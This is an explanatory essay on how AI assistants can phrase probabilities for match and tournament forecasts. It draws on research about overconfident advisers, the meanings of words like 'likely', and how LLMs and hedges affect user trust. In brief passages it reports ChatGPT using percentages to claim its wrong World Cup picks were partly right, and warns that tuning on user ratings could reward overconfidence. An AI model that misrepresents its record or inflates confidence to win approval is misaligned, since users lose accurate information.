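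Part of the effect came from people who saw that their own guess fell outside the interval. In the study with random baseball advice, the interval raised the rate of following the adviser from 45.8% to 58.8% when people's own predictions fell outside it, but only from 26.2% to 28.0% when they fell inside. These results may not carry over fully to picking winners, because someone who thinks Albion will win can't tell from "Rovers, about 57%" whether their own view is unreasonable.

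The 2018 studies presented their advisers as people, but 10 of the 12 later studies used a statistical model, so the tolerance for uncertainty isn't limited to human advisers. A chatbot is harder to classify because it is a statistical model that talks like a person. Neither set of studies seems to have been repeated with a conversational assistant, although other experiments have tested how people react to hedged chatbot answers.

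### Why confident advisers still have an advantage

Older experiments seem to contradict these results. In Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) adds that the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right on the same number of them, and that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

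An invented example shows how poor that choice can be. Suppose two advisers expect all 24 stocks to rise, one giving each stock a 70% chance and the other 95%, and 17 rise. Both have 17 correct picks, but on the yes-or-no Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and where lower is better, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.27. Someone with no opinion who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the second adviser. In the last of Price and Stone's experiments, the extreme numbers even affected how many correct judgements students thought each adviser had made.

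The contradiction with the 2018 studies comes mostly from what people were comparing. Price and Stone's students chose between two advisers who both gave numbers, one moderate and one extreme, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared a number with a flat prediction. People can prefer "57%" to "will win" and also prefer 85% to 57%. There is a sign of this in the 2018 studies, where participants viewed figures such as 73% or 85% more favourably than figures close to 50%, according to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge.

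In Radzevick and Moore's (2011) *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press account of an experiment by Moore in which people guessed weights, explains that buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not the answer on offer, so confidence was one of the few things they could judge by. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but confidence influenced them more. The advisers' answers grew more precise as the game went on, except when buyers had only one adviser and decided whether to buy.

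A similar competition arises when someone asks three chatbots the same question and keeps using the one that sounds surest. A company that adjusts its assistant based on user ratings could also end up rewarding "Rovers, 75%" over "Rovers, 57%". Ratings alone are therefore a bad way to choose the number, even if they help choose the wording around it.

Confidence doesn't impress everyone. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did poorly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. The experiments included sports forecasts. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers looked more expert when their confidence varied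 from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. This should help an honest assistant, which will give different probabilities for different matches, such as 57% for one and 85% for another.

The kind of question may also matter. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) propose in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* that people favour precise predictions when they think the answer is knowable and ranges when they think it depends on chance. In their first study, 299 people compared two financial advisers. One said that a $2,500 investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years, and the other said $5,000 to $7,000. People who saw the return as more random were more likely to favour the range. The same pattern appeared for contractors' bids and climate projections, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

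A correlation doesn't show that beliefs about randomness cause the preference. But the idea would help explain why people wanted confident advisers when guessing weights, which someone could check on a scale, and accepted probabilities for baseball games. It also suggests that people will accept a percentage more readily if the assistant mentions why the result is uncertain, for example that Albion have drawn their last four away games.

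### When a 70% favourite loses

If a calibrated assistant gives each of ten favourites a 70% chance of winning, about three of them will fail to win. If the matches are independent, the chance that all ten win is under 3%. Any regular user will therefore soon see a favourite fail to win, and may blame the assistant.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied this kind of blame in two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants. People imagined that a financial adviser had told them how likely a company's stock was to rise substantially. The adviser used either a word ("likely" or "unlikely") or a number (about 70% or 20% in the first experiment, 75% or 25% in the second). Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast and ended up richer or poorer. They rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved,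 and how far they would trust the adviser in future.

The outcome affected advisers' credibility most. In the first experiment, the combined credibility rating averaged 6.97 when the more likely outcome had happened and 3.92 when it hadn't. For high probabilities, advisers who said "likely" and advisers who gave a number were rated equally well after a success and equally badly after a failure. So a number protects an adviser's credibility no better than a word when a 70% favourite loses. A percentage may still draw less blame than a bare pick, since it includes the chance of being wrong, but Collins and Mandel didn't test this because none of their advisers said flatly that the stock would rise.

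For low probabilities the format did matter. Advisers who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely" if the stock then rose, and less if it didn't. Collins and Mandel think this is because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas a 20% chance leaves the decision open. In the second experiment, credibility depended heavily on whether the advice people read into the forecast had turned out to be good. After allowing for that, the size of the forecast's error made almost no difference.

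They recommend that experts separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice. An assistant that says "Rovers have about a 57% chance" is making a forecast, but one that says "Back Rovers" is giving advice, which the user will judge by whether they won money.

Including the probability also makes it easier for the assistant to be honest about a wrong pick. If Rovers didn't win and the user writes "You said Rovers would win", an assistant that gave only a name can admit the mistake or make excuses. One that said "Rovers, about 57%" can reply that the pick was wrong, that it had given Rovers a 43% chance of not winning, and that one result can't show whether those numbers were good. It shouldn't use the percentage to claim the pick was partly right, as ChatGPT did with many of its wrong picks during the World Cup.

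### When the forecast changes

Suppose the user asks again an hour before kick-off and the assistant now says 64%. Fans already see win probabilities change during games. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How sports fans respond to their teams’ wavering odds of winning*, a researcher describes spending Sundays watching these probabilities fluctuate and wondering, with the marketing professor Evan Polman, how people interpret changing predictions.

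The rise from 57% to 64% does not show that the first answer was wrong or that the number will keep rising, though a user might read it either way. Suppose that at noon Rovers' best striker had an even chance of being fit, and that Rovers had a 64% chance of winning with the striker and 50% without. The right forecast at noon was the average, 57%. That number would probably change later, but it was as likely to fall as to rise. If the expected change had been upward on average, the assistant should have given a higher number at noon.

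Changes in a forecast are harder to follow when the assistant gives a pick without a probability. If Rovers' chance of winning rises from 57% to 80%, the pick stays the same and the user doesn't learn that the chance has risen. In a cup final, a shift from 51–49 to 49–51 flips the pick, so a small change looks like a complete reversal. ChatGPT and Perplexity appeared to reverse their predictions in this way when they switched from Spain to France during the World Cup, although the two teams had been close in the forecasts from the start.

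The clearest revision gives the old number, the new number and the reason, as in "Rovers are up to about 64%, from 57% at noon, because their striker is fit." If the assistant produces a different estimate on a second try without any news, it should say that the difference isn't meaningful.

### One match and one tournament

The best form of answer also depends on how many outcomes are possible. A question about tonight's match has only two or three possible outcomes, but when people asked in June 2026 who would win the World Cup, many teams could have won, and forecasts gave Spain about a 16% chance.

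| Form | "Who wins tonight?" | "Who will win the World Cup?" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | "Rovers." | "Spain." |
| Probability | "57% Rovers, 25% draw, 18% Albion." | "Spain have about a 16% chance." |
| Both | "Rovers, about 57%. A draw is a bit likelier than an Albion win." | "Spain are the favourites, but only at about 16%, so another team will probably win." |

"Rovers" is more likely to be right than wrong, and even a user who reads too much into it usually gains something. "Spain" has an 84% chance of being wrong. "Spain or France" would probably still be wrong, because France's chance was slightly lower than Spain's and their combined chance was less than one in three.

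The bare pick can leave people worse informed about Spain's chances than no answer would. If Spain's real chance is 16%, someone who gives all 48 teams the same chance scores 0.15 on average on the yes-or-no Brier scale, where lower is better. Someone who hears "Spain" and takes it to mean a 60% chance scores 0.33. The pick makes the listener's estimate worse if they take it to mean anything above about 30%, which is easy to do when the assistant has just named Spain as the winner.

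A probability without a pick can also mislead. "Spain have about a 16% chance" could sound as if the assistant thinks little of Spain, even though no team had a better chance. In the football match, a user who hears only that Rovers have a 57% chance may assume that Albion have the other 43%, more than twice their actual chance. Mentioning the draw prevents this.

For most one-line questions, giving both a pick and a probability is the best default because the assistant can't tell which the user wants. Someone who wants a name can stop after "Rovers", and someone making a decision can use the 57%. The well-rated sentence about the Cubs also gave both. But a baseball game has only two possible results, so the favourite's chance is above 50%, and those ratings don't show how people would react to a favourite with a 16% chance. A low number is easier to misread, so the tournament answer needs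 the clause saying that another team will probably win.

Numbers also help people who consult several assistants. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people tend to average numerical forecasts but treat two forecasts of "likely" as adding up to "very likely". Popular assistants mostly draw on the same information, so a second "likely" should barely raise anyone's estimate.

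A pick is enough when the user is clearly asking for fun, wants just a name, or has to enter a single team in a prediction game. The assistant can give the probability if the user follows up. A probability alone is better when the user asks about a particular outcome ("What are Albion's chances?") or when there is no real favourite. If Rovers had a 37% chance of winning and Albion 36%, naming Rovers would imply that the assistant favoured them, even though a one-point difference is well within the error of any forecast. "Too close to call, with each side at a bit over a third" would be more informative.

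## Stating the chance in words or in numbers

An assistant that gives a pick and its chance can state the chance as a number ("Rovers, about 57%") or in words ("Rovers, probably"). OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made words the default. Words sound natural in a chat, but the asker has to guess what chance the assistant meant.

### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951 a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from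 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague responded by attaching odds to eleven phrases, then cut the list to five because they decided the distinctions were too fine for their inexact evidence. Some colleagues hung the resulting chart on their walls, while others laughed at it or objected that it gave ordinary language a false precision.

Psychologists have since asked thousands of people what such terms mean to them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues combined earlier research into a table of 115 terms. Here are some of the averages from that table beside Kent's definitions.

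| Term | Kent's definition | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 92% |
| Very likely | – | 85% |
| Good chance | – | 72% |
| Probable | 63–87% | 68% |
| Likely | Same as "probable" | 66% |
| Better than even | – | 58% |
| Toss-up | 40–60% ("chances about even") | 50% |
| Possible | No odds implied | 46% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the terms come from different studies with different methods. Two of the older studies put "likely" at 70% and 72%. In the combined figures, "quite probable" (60%) is weaker than "probable". The figures for some hedges, such as "I think it's" (63%), come from a seven-point confidence scale that Duan and colleagues rescaled to 0–100%, so they aren't really estimates of probability.

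People also disagree more than the averages show. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies covering 35 terms. For 29 of the terms, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. In one of the studies, from 1989, 115 American psychology students gave readings of "likely" that ran from 50% to 95%. Even "impossible" averaged 7% across studies and "definite" 95%, partly because answers can't go below 0% or above 100%, so any stray answer pulls the average inwards.

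People disagree more about what vaguer terms mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which "possible" covered anything from 17% to 89%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop whose participants had to put a number on "fair chance", the phrase President Kennedy's military chiefs used in 1961 about a plan to overthrow the Cuban government. The participants' answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

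In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes an open online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance. When asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, they split almost evenly. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they don't represent the public, but people this interested in probability words would presumably disagree about them less than most.

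Each person interprets probability terms fairly consistently, but people differ in the numbers they attach to them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example that one reader may consistently take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. People also tend to rank the terms in a similar order, so an assistant can rely on "very likely" sounding stronger than "likely", but not on either term conveying a particular number.

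A probability word has no sharp limits even for a single reader. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) described each word with a *membership function*, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits completely). They estimated these values by having people compare pairs of probabilities. For one reader, "likely" might have a value of 0 at 40%, 0.5 at 60% and 1 at 75%. This reader wouldn't call "likely" wrong for a 60% chance, but would expect the word to mean a higher one.

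### Why the same word can mean different chances

Readers interpret a probability term in light of what they already know about the event. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the same term to mean a higher chance when the event was common. "A good chance of a goal tonight" suggests near certainty, because most football matches have goals, while "a good chance of a hat-trick" suggests much less. Words are therefore especially risky for predictions about tournaments. Someone who knows that 48 teams are competing might fairly say that Spain "have a good chance" at 16%, but a reader who gives the phrase its average meaning would take it as 72%.

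The seriousness of the outcome also affects how people interpret these words. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A likely reason is that speakers soften bad news out of politeness, and listeners correct for it. If an assistant tells someone that their shares will "possibly" fall, the person may suspect it is being tactful.

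That experiment varied how bad an outcome was, which isn't quite the same as how much someone wants it. It seems plausible that hopes matter too, because a vague word leaves more room for them than a figure such as 57% does. A Rovers supporter can take "Rovers are likely to win" to mean 80% and an Albion supporter can take it to mean 55%, and both readings are normal.

Words also draw the reader's attention to one outcome. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) found that people took "a chance" to mean 42% on average and "not completely certain" to mean 52%. Yet "a chance" drew attention to the event happening, and "not completely certain" to it not happening. They also cite research in which people called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it had fallen from 50%, but preferred something like "a small chance" if it had risen from 10%.

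An election forecast is hard to state neutrally in words alone. "Holt still has a chance" and "Holt is unlikely to win" can both describe a 30% chance, but Holt's supporters would much prefer the first. An assistant that sometimes uses one and sometimes the other could look biased even if its forecasts are sound. Giving both candidates' percentages mostly avoids this problem.

### Putting a number beside the word

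Some organisations that write about risk define the words they use for probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "likely" for a chance above 66% and "very likely" for one above 90%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. People's figures tended to be closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even when they could look the definitions up. Their figures matched the definitions better when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

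*Verbal Probabilities* (2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 people, using the official probability terms of US intelligence agencies. Some participants saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, some could click through to a table of definitions, some could hover over a term to see its range, and the rest saw only the words. Only the brackets clearly helped, raising the average match between readers' ranges and the official ones from 32% to 66%. If a company lets its assistant say "likely" and defines the word on a help page, the definition would therefore probably have almost no effect.

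Another approach is to choose definitions that match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) divided 0 to 100% into four ranges, each with its own phrase, to fit people's interpretations of the phrases as closely as possible. Their scale conveyed the intended chances better than the IPCC's.

Official scales also differ. A 60% chance is just enough for "likely" under NATO's 2016 standard for intelligence reports, too low for "likely" on the IPCC's scale, and at the top of "chances about even" on Kent's. An assistant trained on thousands of official documents has therefore learned from text that uses "likely" for incompatible ranges.

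The brackets in these experiments held the range that defines the word, such as 55–80% for "likely". An assistant can usually do better by giving its actual forecast. For tonight's match, "Rovers are favourites, at about 57%" conveys what the assistant knows, most of which "Likely (55–80%)" would leave out.

Numbers don't guarantee understanding either. *Words or numbers?*, a review of research on medicine information, combined results from ten studies. People who read a verbal description of how often a side effect occurs estimated its frequency 10 to 35 percentage points higher than people who read a number. But only 9% to 50% of those who read the number gave the right figure, depending on the study. People with weak number skills may gain less from a percentage, though a simple one like 60% for a football match is presumably easier to understand than a small risk on a leaflet.

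### Two assistants that both say "likely"

People often check one source against another. If two forecasts both describe an event as "likely", people may "count" them and conclude that it is "very likely", whereas they would average two numerical forecasts. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested this in eight studies with 7,334 participants.

Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* describes one of these studies. Participants read two financial advisers' forecasts of whether a share would be higher in a year, then gave their own on a ten-point scale. When both advisers said "rather likely", which was 7 on the scale, more than 29% of participants chose a higher number. When the advisers gave equivalent numbers instead of words, just over 10% did. The researchers found similar effects for real baseball games and when participants bet money on a football game. They tested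 several explanations but found no strong evidence for any one of them.

Teigen and colleagues think the direction of the words causes this. In a study with 597 people, participants were more confident that a share would rise after two forecasts of "a chance" than after one, even though people read "a chance" as less than 50%. Two forecasts of "not completely certain" made them less confident than one. Numbers had a weaker effect, but two forecasts of 30–40% still made participants more confident than one, so percentages reduce the problem without removing it.

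Whether it is a mistake to become more confident depends on where the forecasts come from. Suppose Rovers reach a cup final against City. A final can't end in a draw, and someone who knows nothing about the teams would give each side 50%. Two forecasters each give Rovers a 60% chance, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If their evidence is entirely separate, the odds multiply:

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a chance of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%.

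If both forecasters read the same betting odds, the second forecast adds no information and the combined estimate stays at 60%. Popular assistants are close to this case because their forecasts are nearly identical. A user who hears "likely" from two assistants and concludes "very likely", which people read as about 85% on average, would be overestimating the chance even if the assistants had used separate evidence.

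People can take shared evidence into account if it is obvious enough. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl (2024) asked 241 people to estimate a tennis pair's chance of winning a doubles match, once after hearing from one scout and again after a second scout agreed. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different player. After the second forecast, estimates on a nine-point scale moved 0.38 points further from the middle when the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 points when they had the same evidence. They moved 0.45 points when the forecasts were in words and 0.15 points when they were in numbers. When only forecasts above 50% were considered, however, the difference between words and numbers could have been due to chance.

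The advisers in these experiments were not chatbots, but the results suggest that assistants should give a number and name their source. A number should make users less likely to count agreement twice. Naming the source should help too, because someone who reads "going by bookmakers' odds" in two answers can see that both assistants relied on the same evidence. Otherwise, users have to work out for themselves that the evidence overlaps, which is much less obvious in two chat windows than it was in the tennis study.

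### How models use uncertainty words

Besides the problem of how readers interpret these words, it is unclear whether a language model uses them consistently.

Duan and colleagues tested this with factual questions on science, medicine, mathematics, everyday physics and trivia. They gave models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of uncertainty phrases, told them to use some in their answers, and converted each phrase into a number with the human table. If a model uses the phrases as people do, its right answers should get higher numbers than its wrong ones. This happened more often than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where a right answer had a higher number than a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance.

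A program then found the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o on science questions, these values were very different from the human averages.

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The values suggest that "likely" was among GPT-4o's worst signs of a right answer on these questions, and that "I think" was a better sign than "very likely", the reverse of what a human reader would expect. They don't show that "likely" from GPT-4o means a 0% chance. They measure how phrases went with correct answers, not what the model would say the phrases mean. The program learned from only 300 questions per set, so it saw some phrases rarely. All the printed values are also multiples of 1/31, running from exactly 0 to exactly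 1, so they look more like rescaled ranks than probabilities.

A model that gave words like "perhaps" its own meanings could still be useful if it used them consistently, because a company could learn those meanings and translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a statement, they asked it the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the statement. They then defined the meaning of "perhaps" for that model as its average confidence in the sentences where it used the word.

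These private meanings held up fairly well on new questions of the same kind but not on other kinds. GPT-5's value for a phrase differed from its actual confidence by an average of 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 on different ones. Different phrases also had similar values, so the choice of phrase conveyed little. For most models, much of the apparent consistency in how they ranked phrases came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models gave phrases more consistent values but were no better at distinguishing between them.

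Neither team tested forecasts, and Liu and Cohan's measure of confidence wouldn't suit forecasting. If someone asks an assistant ten times who will win tonight and it answers "Rovers" every time, this measure puts its confidence at 100%, even if Rovers have a 57% chance of winning. The 100% reflects confidence that Rovers are the favourite, not that they will win, and a word such as "probably" could reflect either kind of confidence.

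For forecasts, the assistant can first settle on a number, from a market price or its own estimate, and then pick a word from a fixed list that its developers have checked against how people interpret the words. The wording then depends on the number rather than on the model's habitual phrasing.

### Training for what readers conclude

A company can also train a model to choose its wording based on the forecasts readers make from it. Band, Li and colleagues did this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They call a text calibrated if people who read it make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

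Training had two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B wrote several answers to the same request, and these were combined into one text that expressed more doubt about claims on which the answers disagreed. The model then learned to write such texts directly. In the second stage, it wrote new texts, and a simulated reader used each one to give probabilities for the possible answers to a question. The model's reward was the score those probabilities earned under a proper scoring rule. If the model wrote "almost certainly" about a false claim, the reader gave that claim too high a probability, the score dropped, and the model learned to express less confidence.

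Readers of the trained model's texts gave better-calibrated answers than readers of texts from models trained only to be accurate, and their answers were about as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers, and for scientific questions unlike those used in training.

The method suits casual predictions because its goal is the belief readers end up with. If that belief is near 57%, it doesn't matter whether "probably" is correct by some official scale. But the model was small and is now old, and the questions had known answers. For forecasts, a company would have to train the model on events that have since been decided, with the results hidden from it. The company would also need a simulated reader that interprets "likely" as people do, including the ways they differ. Otherwise, the model would learn to communicate with another model instead of with people.

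### The case for words and the case for numbers

Words fit a conversation. A friend who answered "Who wins tonight?" with "57%" would sound odd, and Ulmer and colleagues note that needless precision can seem pedantic. Using words also helps the assistant avoid claiming more than it knows. If it has found only the league table for an amateur match, "probably the home side" is a fair summary, whereas "54%" suggests a calculation it never made. Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", also argued that many readers want only the general idea and will miss a careful distinction however clearly someone draws it.

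In principle, a number means the same thing to everyone. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people can also use numbers in further calculations, as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to do. A developer can check numerical forecasts by collecting a thousand forecasts of 60% and counting how many came true, but can't do the same for "likely" without first deciding what it meant. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, speakers tend to prefer giving words, while listeners tend to prefer getting numbers. People in the experiments with baseball advice also rated "will probably win" below a percentage.

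Rounding probabilities addresses much of the worry about false precision, because people generally hear multiples of five as approximations, while a figure like 52% sounds exact. Rounding 57% to "about 60%" adds only 0.0009 to the average Brier score on the yes-or-no scale. Small chances need more care, because rounding 2% to the nearest 5% would make it 0%.

When analysts had too little evidence to give odds, Kent wanted them to call an event "possible" and say nothing more about its likelihood. But readers on average take "possible" to mean a little under 50%, so it is better for an assistant with no basis for an estimate to say so directly.

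### A 60% chance in four forms

Suppose the betting odds for the cup final between Rovers and City imply a 60.4% chance that Rovers will win. The assistant could state this chance in several ways, and users could misread each one differently.

| Form | Answer | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Rovers will probably win." | Rovers are strong favourites, at 75% or more. |
| Rounded number | "Rovers have about a 60% chance." | 60% is over half, so Rovers will win. |
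| Frequency | "Rovers would win about 6 out of 10 finals like this one." | Rovers have won six of the last ten meetings. |
| Word with number | "Rovers are slight favourites, at about 60%." | Only "favourites" sticks, and the 60% is forgotten. |

Using the word "probably" carries the greatest risk. If the true chance is 60%, someone who believes that figure has an average Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 70% also scores 0.25, and one who takes it to mean 85% scores about 0.30. Anyone who takes it to mean more than 70% therefore ends up with a worse estimate than if they had never asked. The average reading of "probable" is 68%, so many readers will go above 70%.

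The rounded number is the easiest to use and to check later, but people may read it as a definite prediction and feel misled if City win.

The frequency makes a possible City win more vivid because readers can easily picture the other four finals. But this final will happen only once, and a hurried reader may mistake the sentence for a fact about past results. The frequency works best as a follow-up for someone who asks what 60% means.

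A word paired with a number is the best default. It sounds natural, gives the reader a figure, and tells them how to interpret it. But the word has to match the number. In "Rovers are very likely to win, at about 60%", the two conflict, and it isn't clear which one a reader would believe. Going by how people interpret these phrases on average, "a toss-up" suits 50%, "better than even" suits 55–60%, "likely" suits 65–70% and "very likely" suits about 85%. That makes "probably" slightly too strong for Rovers at either 57% or 60%, though most people would use it.

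## How hedged chatbot answers change what users believe and do

The best wording for Rovers' 57% chance depends on what users do after reading it. In the experiments with human advisers, people rated "I'm not sure, but I think" below a plain prediction, but that doesn't show how they treat a chatbot that hedges. In more recent experiments, people see a chatbot's answer with or without signs of doubt, and researchers record whether they believe it, check it or reject it. Most of these experiments use factual questions, so applying their results to forecasts requires some care.

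### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. The first group saw plain answers. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

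| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same final answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised their accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

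When Kim and colleagues directly compared first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" with impersonal ones such as "It's not clear", the only clear difference was that the first-person group was less keen to use the system. That doesn't show that first-person hedges work better. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for plain answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell less, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and the drop was not statistically significant. First-person hedges may have made people warier of everything the system told them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, about 44% of the first-person group's final answers were correct, compared with 33% in each of the other two groups that saw AI answers.

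The gain in accuracy also depended on how often the AI was wrong. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. In the first-person group, participants were 8.4 points more accurate with hedged answers than with plain ones when the AI was wrong, and 3.0 points less accurate when it was right. By those figures, random hedges improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that adding hedges at random to a fairly reliable assistant's answers would make its users less accurate.

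Hedges can have much larger effects when people have little other information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a simulated trivia question after reading a short phrase.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
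| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, but the gap between 4% and 96% is not. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people saw a full explanation with links and still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers. A one-line forecast is more like the trivia task, so its wording may matter more than the medical results suggest.

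### What models know and what readers think they know

A language model's internal calculations give some indication of whether its answer is right, but readers see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information readers miss. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

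One of their measures is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but the confidence of people who read the models' normal explanations scored only 59% to 60%. Readers also mostly overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how confident the answers sounded and how long they were. People thought an answer was least likely to be correct when it said "I am not sure", more likely with "I am somewhat sure", and most likely with "I am sure". They also trusted longer answers more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

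The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording already matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In that subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for matching wording to confidence, although the researchers simulated the matching afterwards and didn't test it on new people.

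People judged the answers more accurately but didn't make better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them. Someone asking about a football match often can't improve on the model's answer either, but can still use the doubt when making plans. A fan who hears that Rovers are only slight favourites to reach the final can wait before booking a hotel.

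Long answers are a particular risk for forecasts because it is easy to write a lot about a football match. Three paragraphs on Rovers' form, their striker and their home record could make a 57% chance feel like 75%. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources. In a casual forecast, naming a source is therefore probably more useful than adding another reason why Rovers should win.

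### Marking doubt in words, steps or whole answers

An assistant can also show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. The participants were split into four groups of 48, and all saw the same text. One group saw only the text, one also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and one saw red shading on the words the model had been less sure of.

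| | No marking | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct final answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking doubtful words in the AI's answers made people agree with it more often (odds ratio 1.62), whether it was right or wrong. Scores for the whole answer and for reasoning steps left agreement about the same but made people less confident in their own answers, by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively.

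People also checked less when the steps were scored. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no markings, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The diagram may have made it look as if someone had already done the checking. None of the displays clearly changed accuracy.

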